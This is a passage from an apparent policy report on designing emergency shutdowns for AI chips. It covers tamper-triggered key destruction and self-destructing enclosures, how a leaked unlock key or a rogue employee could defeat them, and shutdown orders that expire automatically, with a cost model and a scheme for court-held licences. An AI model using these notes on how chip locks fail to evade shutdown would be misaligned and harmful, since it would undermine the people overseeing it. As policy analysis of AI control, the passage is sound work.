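Long shutdowns add another risk. The sensors need a battery to work when the power is off, so designers must decide what happens when the battery runs down. If a flat battery counted as tampering, a long shutdown could destroy the chips that officials had tried to preserve.

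Some responses to tampering are less final. One option is to derive a secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a fine mesh in its walls. Opening the enclosure changes these measurements and so destroys the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that this protects the chip even when it is switched off and has no battery.

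If that key unlocked software that the chip needed to run, tampering would disable the chip without breaking it. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could reinstall the software in a new enclosure. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a determined attacker could unlock all its chips by obtaining the software once, and that a single rogue employee could leak it.

The right choice depends on who owns the chips. Where inspectors can visit and the government can punish the owner, seals and cameras should be enough, and a mistake would not destroy the chips. Against a hostile state that is prepared to break the lock openly, evidence of tampering would come too late, so self-destruction is easier to justify. Buyers in such a state would also have the strongest reason to refuse the chips.

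### Shutdowns that end automatically

A shutdown that expires unless officials renew it is harder to abuse. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, emergency orders from the environmental regulator can last up to 60 days. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting and who can certify that the company has met them.

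Aviation regulators, by contrast, can ground an aircraft with no end date. The US regulator did this to the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the aircraft returned to service only after the regulator specified the necessary repairs in November 2020. An open-ended stop is safer if the danger is real, but it works only if engineers can identify and fix the problem, and they may be unable to do so for a hidden copy of an AI system.

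A halt with an end date can still cause lasting harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

The model gives a rough guide to when automatic expiry is worthwhile. Suppose that, without a deadline, officials would leave a needless lock in place after half of all false alarms, and that a deadline would prevent this. The deadline would then save 40 on average. But officials might fail to renew a lock that is containing a real threat, perhaps because they disagree. Automatic expiry is worthwhile if the chance of this mistake is below about 29% when H is 1,000, or 2.5% when H is 10,000.

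Licence-gated chips stay locked until somebody signs a licence, so an authoriser could prolong a shutdown past its deadline by not signing. One solution would be to sign a post-dated licence at the start of the shutdown and give it to a court, which would release it on the deadline unless officials had renewed the order. The owner could not hold this licence, because officials could not reliably cancel it after handing it over.

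A gradual restart would make mistakes less harmful. When an order expired, the court could first release licences for a small share of the chips, isolated from outside networks, and watch for signs of trouble before releasing more. If officials caught three-quarters of mistaken restarts this way before they did any harm, the acceptable chance of a mistake would rise from 2.5% to about 10% when H is 10,000. When H is 1,000, automatic expiry would always be worthwhile.
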